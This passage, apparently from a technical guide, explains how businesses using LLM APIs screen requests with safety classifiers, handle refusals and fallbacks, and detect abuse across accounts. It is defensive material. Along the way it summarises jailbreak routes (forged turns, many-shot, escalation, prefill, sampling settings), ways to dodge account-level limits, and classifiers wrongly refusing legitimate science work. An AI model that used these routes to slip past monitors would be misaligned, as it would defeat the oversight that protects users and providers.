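2. Decide which settings customers need to influence at all. For most products this is none, or a choice between named options. If a writing tool really needs a range of temperatures, keep it narrow and have the server reject values outside it.
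3. Check what the platform does with each setting. Send a value that the provider's documentation forbids and see whether the request fails. If it succeeds, a gateway is probably dropping or changing the setting, and earlier tests may have used different values from those on record.
4. Test the product at the default setting and at both ends of any permitted range, with several attempts per request. Include harmful requests, harmless ones that resemble them, and cases where the right answer doesn't fit the schema. Record the share of requests that failed at least once as well as the average.
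5. Repeat the tests after any change to the model, the settings, the schemas, the gateway or the hosting software. Between tests, track how often the assistant refuses, reaches its token limit or replies in the wrong language.

The server also has to recognise refusals. When a safety classifier declines a request to Opus 5.5, the API returns the normal success code and reports the refusal in a separate field. If the shop's software checks only the code, it may try to read the missing answer as a complaint record, then show the customer an error or save an empty record that nobody follows up.

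## Screening requests and replies with classifiers

The refusals that Opus 5.5 reports in a separate field come from a safety classifier. The classifier can be a separate, usually smaller model or a program that reads the main model's activations. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software acts on any exchange that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags.

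Validating fields limits who can write each part of a request. A classifier checks the meaning of the text, so it can also catch a harmful message in a field the sender is allowed to write.

### The request, the reply or both

An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. If it blocks the request, the user sees nothing harmful and the provider saves the cost of a reply. But it has to predict the reply from the request, and a prefill or sampling setting can change the reply without making the request look more harmful. An output classifier checks the reply itself, so it can detect harmful text regardless of how the user got the model to produce it.

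| Route of manipulation | Check on the request | Check on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Forged turn | Can catch it by reading the whole history | Sees the result |
| Many invented examples | Can catch them, but long harmless text may hide them | Sees the result |
| Escalation | Misses it if each message is harmless alone | Sees the result, but may miss a harmful whole made of harmless parts |
| Prefill | Sees the opening but not what it will draw out | Sees the result, if it reads the opening too |
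| Sampling settings | Misses them | Sees the result |
| Forced output schema | Misses it unless it reads the schema | Sees the result |

An output classifier that reads only the reply may lack the context to judge it. For example, "Use 40 ml and leave it overnight" could be advice on descaling a kettle or a step in making something dangerous. An exchange classifier can tell these apart because it reads the request and the reply together.

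These classifiers will miss most accidental errors. If a carelessly written schema causes a model to record a customer's electric shock as minor damage, the text contains nothing prohibited, so only ordinary testing will reveal the fault.

### The last message or the whole conversation

Checking only the last message takes little compute, but it misses escalation over the conversation and forged histories in which the last message just accepts an offer from an earlier turn. Checking the whole conversation takes more compute and can miss a short harmful passage among the surrounding text, so the two checks work best together.

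Integrators who run a classifier on the whole conversation need to plan for repeated flags. The caller resends the history with each request, so one flagged message can cause the classifier to flag every later request in that conversation, including a customer's harmless question about delivery.

### Blocking, stopping or handing over

Software can use a classifier to block a request before the model answers, but this catches only what the request reveals. It can also use one to stop a reply while the model is writing it. This catches harmful text drawn out by a prefill or an API setting, but the user may already have read the first part.

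A third option is to hand the request to another model, so that honest users still get an answer after a false alarm. However, the second model receives the same history, including any forged turns, so it must either have adequate safeguards or be too weak in that subject to do much harm. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company sets safeguards for each model and subject according to the model's capability. Depending on the subject, a flagged request may go to a less capable model or get no answer.

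### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's best-documented classifiers guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on the great majority of questions in a subject. They reasoned that a person without expertise would need many correct and detailed answers to build a weapon, and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

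The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language describing permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. Anthropic gave the rules to a model without refusal training, which wrote requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful replies. Anthropic then translated and paraphrased these examples, added known jailbreak techniques to them, and had a model generate further attacks. It also added harmless text from contractors so that the classifiers would learn what ordinary use looks like. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

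The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier gives a new score after each token, estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. If y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and t₁, …, t_T are its tokens, training minimises

L = λ · L_next + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₛ)), summed over s from 1 to T

Here p is the classifier's estimate after s tokens. L_BCE is the binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L_next is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. If the threshold is 0.9 and the estimates after four successive tokens are 0.02, 0.10, 0.55 and 0.93, the server stops the reply at the fourth token. Since the server can't reverse that decision, Anthropic gradually changed the training from using the current estimate to using the highest estimate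 so far.

To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) on ten questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, though nine answered more than six at that level.

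Sharma and colleagues then reran a sample of the attackers' prompts to see what each layer contributed:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| With an input classifier added | 2% |
| With input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The first rate is low, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. In this sample, the classifiers did far more than the model's own training. But the early version was unusable because it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

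An improved version, with rules about chemical weapons only, reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It refused about 19 more of 5,000 ordinary conversations (0.38%) and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The attacks were prepared in advance, so this result is weaker evidence than the bounty programme of how well the system resists people who adapt to it.

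### Why Anthropic began to judge request and reply together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that exploited the separation between the input classifier, which checked only the request, and the output classifier, which checked only the reply. They replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then repeatedly checks the growing reply in the context of that request. In their test, the exchange classifier worked without a separate output classifier.

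The test measured how often attackers found a high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older system and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, so chance could explain part of the difference. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run.

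A two-stage system reduced the compute needed for screening. A small classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger classifier that used three times as much compute per exchange. The first stage used about 0.33 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the second used 0.10. The first stage accounts for 77% of the total, so making it more efficient saves the most.

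### Using the model's own signals

The final design replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which reuses activations that the guarded model computes anyway. At token t, the probe calculates

p = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

where ψₜ contains the model's activations from all layers, W and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. For a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

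The probe needed two changes in training. First, the researchers averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger a flag. Second, they weighted each position by how harmful the averaged score z̄ₜ suggested the text was:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The weights help because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two replies share a harmless opening, but one later becomes harmful. Training on every position equally would push the probe's estimate for that opening towards 50%. With τ = 1 and scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions, the third gets 99.8% of the weight, so the opening has little effect on training.

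When the probe's score is high enough, the server also consults a separate classifier, and the final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The pair worked better than two separate classifiers because their mistakes overlapped less. The table compares the four systems, with the cost of the older one set to 100:

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Live requests flagged for refusal |
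|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about 1/40 of the compute of the exchange classifier and about 1/29 of that of the older one. Anthropic measured its 0.05% refusal rate on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, recording the verdicts without acting on them. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the older classifier's 0.38% from 2025, but the exchange classifier and the two-stage system in the table flagged slightly less, so its main advantage over those two is that it needs less compute.

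Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the last system over about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. Researchers have still defeated classifiers of this kind, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are abusive. Its classifier detects 95% of abuse and has a false positive rate of 0.5%. It flags 95 abusive exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones (0.5% of 999,900). In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and π the share of exchanges that are abusive, the share of flags that are correct is

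dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

In this case, only 1.9% of flags are correct, or about one in 54. Blocking every flagged exchange may still be reasonable if the subject is weapons and a mistake means a user loses only one answer. Closing an account after a single flag would punish about 50 honest users for each abuser, so decisions about accounts need further signals.

A cheap first stage changes these numbers because it only decides what deserves a closer look. Suppose it catches 99% of the abuse and wrongly passes on 5% of harmless exchanges. The second stage then reads about 50,000 exchanges instead of a million. The table assumes that it catches 95% of the abuse it receives:

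| System | Abusive exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Two stages, second wrong on 0.5% of harmless exchanges it reads | 94 | 250 | 27% |
| Two stages, second wrong on 5% of harmless exchanges it reads | 94 | 2,500 | 3.6% |

The second row holds only if the two stages make unrelated mistakes. In practice, the first stage sends the second the difficult cases, such as a pharmacist's question about poisons, and these are likely to be hard for the second stage too. Pairing a probe with a separate classifier helps because they make different mistakes.

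When abuse is rare, most of the flags from even a very good classifier can be false. A classifier that flags 0.05% of exchanges will produce 500 flags per million. If only 100 of those million exchanges are abusive, at least 400 of the flags are false.

### Open classifiers

An integrator can't download Anthropic's classifiers, but several companies publish their own. Meta's Llama Guard 4 (2025) has 12 billion parameters. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists it as offering no explanations or user-defined categories, both of which OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard offers.

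OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that reads a written policy each time it checks a text. Anthropic's classifiers learn their rules during training, so changing the policy means retraining them. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the kitchen shop could add a rule about dangerous mixtures of cleaning products and apply it the same day. Developers can also read the model's reasoning to see why it flagged something. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies for products that young people use.

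The model comes in two sizes. The larger one fits on a single H100 data-centre processor, according to OpenAI's description page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, which recommends the smaller 20b version where speed matters.

The flexibility reduces accuracy. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models had to judge each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted only if every judgement was correct. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and OpenAI's internal tool 52.2%. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. These results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because OpenAI measured agreement with labels on fixed texts, while Anthropic measured how often paid attackers succeeded.

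The text under review may also contain instructions aimed at the classifier. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b as a chat assistant, the model followed the system message in only 51% of cases where a user tried to override it. OpenAI doesn't recommend using the model for chat, and the test didn't involve classification, but the result is still a reason for integrators to pass the text as JSON and to test their classifier on text that contains such instructions.

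Llama Guard 4 now seems a weak choice. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared 15 open classifiers in one benchmark and ranked Llama Guard 4 well below Qwen3Guard and also below the older Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters. The paper introduces a rival product, so its ranking calls for some caution.

Speed can conflict with accuracy too. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) looked for a model that could keep a company's agents to their assigned tasks while taking under 100 milliseconds. The fastest candidate took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. The chosen model took 95 milliseconds and approved 99% to 100%. The fastest candidate let through only 18% of targeted attacks, so a tester who measured only blocked attacks might have picked it.

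OpenAI combines the two kinds of classifier in its own products. Small, fast models pick out texts on sensitive subjects such as biology, and a reasoning model then reviews them. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total computing power. Sometimes the review runs alongside the conversation, so the user doesn't have to wait and OpenAI can still intervene afterwards. That arrangement would suit a shop's chatbot better than a service where even the first harmful sentence does damage.

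### Handling a refusal

Software that uses a Claude model with built-in classifiers will undercount refusals if it checks only for the stop reason "refusal", which marks classifier refusals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes these from rejected inputs, which return a 400 error, and from refusals that the model writes as ordinary text.

A classifier refusal may include a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", but the category can also be empty, so the software should check the stop reason to detect refusals. Monitoring based on errors misses these refusals, and those in a batch (a set of requests processed together) are marked "succeeded". Anthropic therefore advises integrators to log each refusal as a separate event.

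If no other model takes over, the server also has to remove or reword the blocked turn in the conversation history. Suppose a customer asks about mixing two cleaning products and the classifier stops the reply. If that turn stays unchanged and she then asks about delivery, she will probably get a refusal again. The server can keep the full transcript in a separate record for review.

### Withdrawing text that is already on the screen

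A refusal can arrive when part of the reply is already on the customer's screen. Anthropic tells developers to treat the partial text as incomplete and discard it. To do so, the shop's server has to signal the browser to replace the text with a fixed message. The server should also leave the partial text out of the stored history and cancel any tool call in it. Otherwise, a refund might go through based on a reply that the classifier had stopped.

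Removing streamed text doesn't help if the customer has already read it, and a program that records the stream will keep a copy. An email, a text message or a voice reply can't be withdrawn, so the server should wait for the complete reply before sending any of it. In chat, the server can compromise by holding back the most recent few dozen tokens, which gives the classifier time to act before the customer sees them.

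The code that stops a streamed reply needs testing as much as the classifier does. One report in Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault that had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier raised a flag.

### Fallback models

According to Anthropic, Claude's own apps switch models automatically after a flag on Claude Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, but API customers have to configure this themselves. They can let Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category or name up to three fallback models. Claude Haiku 5.5 doesn't support this server-side option, so the customer's software must resend requests flagged on that model.

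If the reply is streamed, the second model continues from the text the first had already written. That text stays valid, so the server should withdraw it only if the final stop reason is a refusal. If the reply isn't streamed, the second model starts again without that text. An integrator worried that a bad opening will influence the second model, as a prefill would, can choose unstreamed replies.

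If the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal. Background jobs and retries need their own fallback settings, and Anthropic suggests setting an alert for when refusals outnumber replies from fallback models. After a switch, later requests in that conversation may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so one false alarm can affect the quality of several answers.

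The server should record which model wrote each reply, because a tester might otherwise attribute one model's answers to another. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes this feature in Inspect, the institute's testing software.

### Checks before the model runs

Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes a feature that lets companies apply their own rules to their staff's use of Claude, for example to stop employees from pasting in customers' card numbers. The feature left beta in October 2026. Before the model runs, Anthropic sends the conversation to a server chosen by the company and waits for a verdict of "allow" or "deny". With an additional setting, Anthropic also requests a verdict before Claude uses a tool. A company can begin in "shadow mode", which records the verdicts without enforcing them.

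The hooks leave several gaps. They don't check Claude's final reply before the user sees it, so a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt gets through. The security server never receives system prompts or the contents of images. It can only allow or deny, so it can't remove a card number and let the rest pass.

API customers can't use the feature, so the kitchen shop has to build its own equivalent. Its server can send the customer's message to a classifier and the model at the same time, then hold the reply until the classifier's verdict arrives. This saves time, but the shop pays for replies it never shows. The server should wait for the verdict before it runs any tool that moves money or data.

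Every external check can fail, and the integrator must decide in advance what happens when it does. Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* describes a default limit of five seconds for the security server to return a verdict. If the server is late or returns an error, Anthropic either blocks the request or lets it through uninspected, depending on the integrator's choice. After repeated failures, Anthropic stops calling the server for a while and applies that choice to every request. Blocking is safer for sensitive data, but an outage at the security server then stops everyone's work.

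### When the classifier can't read everything

A classifier with a shorter context window than the model leaves part of a long request unchecked. If the model accepts a million tokens and the classifier 100,000, software that silently cuts the text to fit will drop 90% of a request that fills the model's window. The server should split requests that are too long for the classifier into chunks or reject them.

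The same gap can arise in ordinary web software. Anthropic sends transcripts to a company's security server in full, and they can reach about 10 megabytes. But nginx, a common web server, rejects anything over 1 megabyte by default. Anthropic counts the rejection as a failure, so a company that lets requests through after failures would leave its longest prompts uninspected. Raising the limit fixes this, and the company can check the fix by sending a very long harmless prompt.

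Published results may not cover such lengths either. Cunningham and colleagues truncated recorded jailbreaks to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with other classifiers.

### The case against classifiers

Scientists can reasonably complain that a low average refusal rate hides how often their own requests are refused. Suppose a classifier blocks 500 of a million exchanges, and 400 of those are among the 2,000 exchanges by professional biologists. The refusal rate is 0.05% overall but 20% for the biologists. Anthropic's own results support the complaint. The extra refusals in 2025 were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and the 2026 probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

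Anthropic acknowledges that useful biology and security work can trigger refusals. Since September 2026, it has charged for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories, including biology, because it measures few false positives in those categories. It doesn't charge for such refusals in the cyber category, which suggests that more of them are mistakes. Anthropic says it aims to support legitimate biology and defensive security, and it offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified. Verification helps established laboratories more than students or independent researchers, who may find it harder to qualify.

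Privacy is a separate objection, since a classifier processes every conversation to find a few abusive ones. Sending transcripts to an outside security company gives that company access to them, sometimes with the user's email address attached. Some models limit privacy even without hooks. For example, Anthropic must keep data from Claude Fable 5.2 for 30 days unless it expressly agrees otherwise. A team can avoid sharing text with another company by running an open classifier on its own machines, and it can store only scores and the few exchanges that need review.

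The hardest objection is that tests on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks can't show how a classifier will perform against an attacker who studies it and adapts. Anthropic's bounty programmes are better evidence, but participants in 2025 earned the full reward for answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to go further. They also concentrated on the grading, which turned out to be the weakest part of the system. Some gained points with very long answers that scored higher than their usefulness justified.

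Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, and its score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference suggests that a patient attacker could find a method that degrades the answers less. An integrator should therefore expect to retrain or replace a classifier during a product's life, and keep the main model's refusals as a backup.

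## Detecting abuse across requests and accounts

A classifier evaluates one exchange or one conversation at a time. Suppose a customer opens 40 conversations in an hour and asks for the same prohibited thing in slightly different words. The classifier makes 40 separate decisions, and a single mistake gives the customer an answer. Software that compares the requests can detect the pattern, even if most of them look harmless individually.

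### Signals that appear only in aggregate

Each of these signals has an innocent explanation as well as a hostile one:

| Signal | Possible abuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many near-identical requests | Retrying until chance produces an answer | Software that resends after a time-out |
| Sudden jump in context length | A many-shot attack | A customer's first long document |
| Unusual settings | An attempt to weaken refusals | An old version of the integrator's code |
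| Rejected fields | Someone probing the server | A faulty update to the web page |
| A refusal, then an answer to a reworded request | A manipulation that worked | An honest user explaining what she meant |

The number of accounts producing a signal helps distinguish bugs from probing. If hundreds of customers start sending an unknown field within minutes of a release, the shop has probably introduced a bug. A single customer who sends a different unknown field every few seconds is likely probing the server.

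The shop's server builds each request, so customers can't add a prefill or a sampling value. If the provider starts rejecting requests under the shop's API key because they contain either one, the likely cause is a fault in the shop's code or a stolen key. In November 2026, Anthropic began testing an allowlist that blocks requests from network addresses the integrator has not listed, which limits where a thief can use a key.

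### What to log

The shop's server can write one record for each request, containing:

- the time, the conversation identifier and a pseudonym for the customer
- the version of the system prompt and settings, and the model that wrote the reply
- the number of input and output tokens
- the names of any rejected fields, and any error code
- the classifier scores and the reason the reply ended
- any tool calls
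- a fingerprint of the customer's text, for comparing requests

The shop should store the text itself separately, let fewer people open it, and delete it sooner. A plain hash of an email address makes a poor pseudonym, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A random number or a keyed hash avoids this problem.

A shop can detect repeated abuse only within the period its records cover. If it acts only after three flags but deletes everything after 30 days, someone who makes one attempt every 20 days will never reach the limit. Keeping daily flag counts for longer than the conversations helps, but privacy law also limits how long the shop can keep them. In the EU, a company may keep personal data no longer than the purpose for processing it requires, and a pseudonym still counts as personal data for a shop that can link it to a customer.

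### Building a baseline

A request of 28,000 tokens is strange in a kettle shop's support chat and ordinary in a tool for reviewing contracts. The integrator therefore needs a separate baseline for each product. One simple measure is

score = (x − m) / (1.48 × d)

where x is the new value, m is the median of recent values, and d is the median distance from m. The factor 1.48 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the values follow a bell curve. Medians are useful here because a few extreme conversations barely change them.

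Suppose the shop's conversations have a median length of 1,200 tokens, and their median distance from that length is 400 tokens. A conversation of 2,000 tokens scores 1.4, and one of 28,000 scores 45. The second is worth reviewing, although the customer may only have pasted in a long email chain.

The shop can compute the same score against each account's own history, so that a regular customer who always writes at length doesn't trigger a review every week. New accounts have no history, so the shop has to compare them with the product's baseline, perhaps with lower limits. Anthropic found the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse in new accounts, and started enforcing its check on edited histories with those accounts. An attacker could raise an account's own baseline by making requests longer each week, so the product's baseline and fixed limits should apply to older accounts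 too.

### Grouping similar requests

An exact match finds only identical requests. To find near-copies, software can split each text into overlapping sequences of words and calculate

similarity = sequences found in both texts / sequences found in either text

"My kettle arrived with a cracked lid" and "My kettle arrived with a broken lid" each contain five three-word sequences. Of the seven distinct sequences, three appear in both messages, so the similarity is 43%. One changed word lowers the similarity a lot in a short message and very little in a long prompt, so this method works best on long prompts that someone reuses with small edits. Paraphrases and translations may share no sequences with the original. For these, a team can use an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

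The shop should start from requests that the model refused or a classifier flagged, then search for similar ones from any account, because grouping all messages would mostly produce groups of honest complaints about cracked lids. Reviewers should look first at the requests in each group that the model answered. If the model refused a request at 14:02 and answered a reworded version at 14:05, either the refusal was unnecessary or a manipulation worked, and the reviewer can compare the two texts.

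### How many flags justify action

Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 0.5%, and the shop acts when an account collects three flags in a day. If an account sends n requests and each has an independent chance f of a flag, the chance of at least three flags is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ − n·f·(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ − [n(n − 1)/2]·f²·(1 − f)ⁿ⁻²

The subtracted terms are the chances of zero, one and two flags. For a harmless account with 50 requests a day, these are 77.8%, 19.6% and 2.4%, which leaves about a 0.2% chance of three or more flags. For an abusive account that makes 20 attempts, each flagged half the time, that chance is over 99.9%. Acting on a single flag would affect 22% of the harmless accounts every day.

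But with 100,000 harmless accounts, a rate of 0.2% means that about 200 reach three flags each day by chance. Over 30 days, about 6% of the harmless accounts, or 6,000, do so at least once. If another 100 accounts are abusive and all of them reach three flags on a given day, they make up only about a third of the accounts that do.

Real flags on the same account are also correlated, because people tend to ask about the same subjects repeatedly. Suppose 5% of the harmless accounts belong to pharmacists, chemists and others whose requests trigger a flag 10% of the time, while the rest never trigger one. The average false positive rate is still 0.5%, but each specialist has an 89% chance of reaching three flags in a day. About 4,400 harmless accounts, rather than 200, then reach the limit.

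Correlated errors can also hide abuse. If the classifier catches every attempt that uses one wording and misses every attempt that uses another, it may still catch half of all attempts, but it will never flag an attacker who uses only the second wording.

The integrator can reduce the problem by counting each flagged message only once, even if the server resends it with the history. Before enforcing any limits, the integrator should also replace the assumed rates with measured ones by counting how many ordinary accounts reach each limit.

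### Slowing, reviewing and suspending

A mild response needs less evidence than a severe one. The shop could use these steps:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One flag or one rejected field | Log it |
| Three distinct flags in a day | Slow the account, and hold each reply until a fuller check has finished |
| Further flags, or an answered request in a suspicious group | Have a person read the exchanges |
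| Confirmed deliberate abuse | Suspend access to the chat, and explain how to appeal |
| Signs of immediate serious harm | Suspend access at once, and have a person review the case the same day |

Limiting an account to one message a minute makes 1,000 attempts at abuse take almost 17 hours, but an honest customer asking about a broken kettle will hardly notice the limit. A suspension should block only the chat, so that a wrongly suspended customer can still get her refund by phone.

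OpenAI describes a similar series of steps for GPT-5. If a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI can delay the reply while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it can block the user completely. An integrator whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels receives errors and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice about an extra check does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. A company that slows an account should be equally careful not to accuse the user in its own notice.

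Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account. Twenty of the shop's customers with two flags each could trigger a warning to the shop, even if none of them reached the shop's own limit. The shop should track total flags as well as flags per customer.

### Appeals

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number appealed.

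The share of mistaken bans could be higher or lower than that. Most banned users did not appeal, and someone who runs a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal for each one. Anthropic also bans accounts created in unsupported countries, so the total includes more than bans for harmful prompts. The figures do show that a provider can wrongly ban tens of thousands of people in six months, so an integrator needs a working appeals process before it suspends anyone.

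Users banned by Anthropic can log in to appeal, delete their account or, within some limits, export their data. An integrator can offer something similar. It should tell suspended customers which rule they seem to have broken, without revealing the detection threshold, and have someone other than the first reviewer decide the appeal. While an appeal is open, the integrator should pause deletion of the relevant exchanges. If the appeal succeeds, it should also clear the flags that led to the suspension, or the next false alarm will suspend the customer again.

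### Learning from a few observed attacks

A reviewer who finds a successful manipulation can use it to improve the classifier. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much a single example helps. They tested six kinds of jailbreak, including many-shot and Crescendo attacks, against GPT-4o and two small open models. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, screened the requests.

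For each kind of attack, the researchers took one successful example and had another model write up to 1,000 variations aimed at other harmful requests, a step they call jailbreak proliferation. They prefilled the writing model's reply to make it cooperate, which is a defensive use of the technique. They then compared five ways of learning from the results, including writing text-matching rules, adding similar examples to the classifier's prompt, and fine-tuning the classifier.

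Fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example per attack, it reduced the average success rate by 99.6% on new attempts of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as many-shot attacks with more examples. Text-matching rules also did well on attempts of the same kind but much worse on altered ones.

Most of the improvement came from the invented variations. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on only the observed examples, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12% of the time. With the full set of variations, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the harmless training examples and test requests came from the same collection, which probably made the classifier look better than it would on unfamiliar traffic.

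Peng and colleagues assume that someone notices the first successful attack. Grouping and review can help find it, because a jailbreak that nobody finds can't be used for training. The approach also comes too late if one answer is enough to cause serious harm. They consider it better suited to misuse that needs a long series of exchanges, and they warn that attackers who know how the system learns may design attacks around it.

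### Telling the provider which customer sent a request

A provider sees the same API key on every request from the shop, so it cannot tell customers apart unless the shop identifies them. OpenAI accepts a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* advises developers to hash the username or email address and to send a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. A session ID gives weak protection because a blocked visitor may be able to get a new one by clearing the browser's cookies.

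Without these identifiers, one customer's abuse can cause everyone to lose access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation for suspicious activity if the organisation sends no identifiers. If it does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. When requests through the gateway OpenRouter lack an end-user identifier, they reach the provider under one identity for the whole account, so a block triggered by one user can affect all the account's users.

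The shop's server has to set the identifier itself. If the browser supplied it, a blocked customer could change it, or send another customer's identifier and get that person blocked. That block could last, because OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier. Suspensions under its cybersecurity checks are temporary, though, and users can ask support to lift them before the seven days end.

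Anthropic launched its equivalent, user profiles, on 20 October 2026. An integrator registers each end customer and sends the profile's identifier in a header with every request. Anthropic can then restrict or ban one customer instead of the whole organisation. A day later it added fields that show whether it has restricted or banned a profile. It is also testing automatic notifications for the integrator's server.

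According to Anthropic's *List User Profiles*, a profile can include a country, a hashed email address and the date the customer joined the integrator's service. Anthropic does not verify these details. An integrator could carelessly register all its customers under one profile, losing the benefit of separate profiles, or dishonestly keep creating new ones for the same abuser. The integrator's total across all profiles is therefore still useful to the provider.

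### Stored conversations and zero retention

Many businesses pay for zero data retention, under which the provider deletes prompts and replies once it has processed them, making it hard to compare requests made on different days. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company's safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, although some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions.

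Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives the same reason for requiring 30 days of storage for the company's strongest models, which is that some misuse is detectable only across many requests. Automated systems review the stored data by default, and Anthropic deletes it after that period unless it belongs to a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it. Requests for these models return an error if they come from a part of an organisation's account that has storage turned off. If an integrator has promised its customers zero retention, upgrading to one of these models can therefore either break that promise or stop its product from working.

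Both companies are now trying to monitor across requests without holding the text themselves. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it designed its system with businesses that found storage difficult, especially in regulated industries. The data can stay in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the alerts also go to the customer, who has to employ people to read them. If nobody reads them, no one will act on the abuse the system detects.

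OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, looks for misuse across related interactions, and customers must provide the storage for it. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Customers have less work than if they had to read every alert, but OpenAI has less information for recognising false alarms.

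### Where account-level detection fails

An attacker can spread attempts over many accounts. If twenty attempts are split evenly across ten accounts, no account reaches three flags. Grouping similar requests across accounts can still find these attempts, but the attacker can vary the wording. According to Anthropic, distillation campaigns often use thousands of fake accounts. On several recent models, Anthropic now prevents an account from using reasoning blocks that an unlinked account produced, partly so that a banned distiller can't continue with the same transcripts from another account.

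Integrators can link accounts that share a payment card, a device or a network address. A shared card is fairly strong evidence that one person controls both accounts, while a shared address may only mean that two students use the same university network. Making accounts harder to create also helps, but it inconveniences honest users. Business Today (2026) reports that Claude users objected when Anthropic began asking some of them for an identity document and access to their camera.

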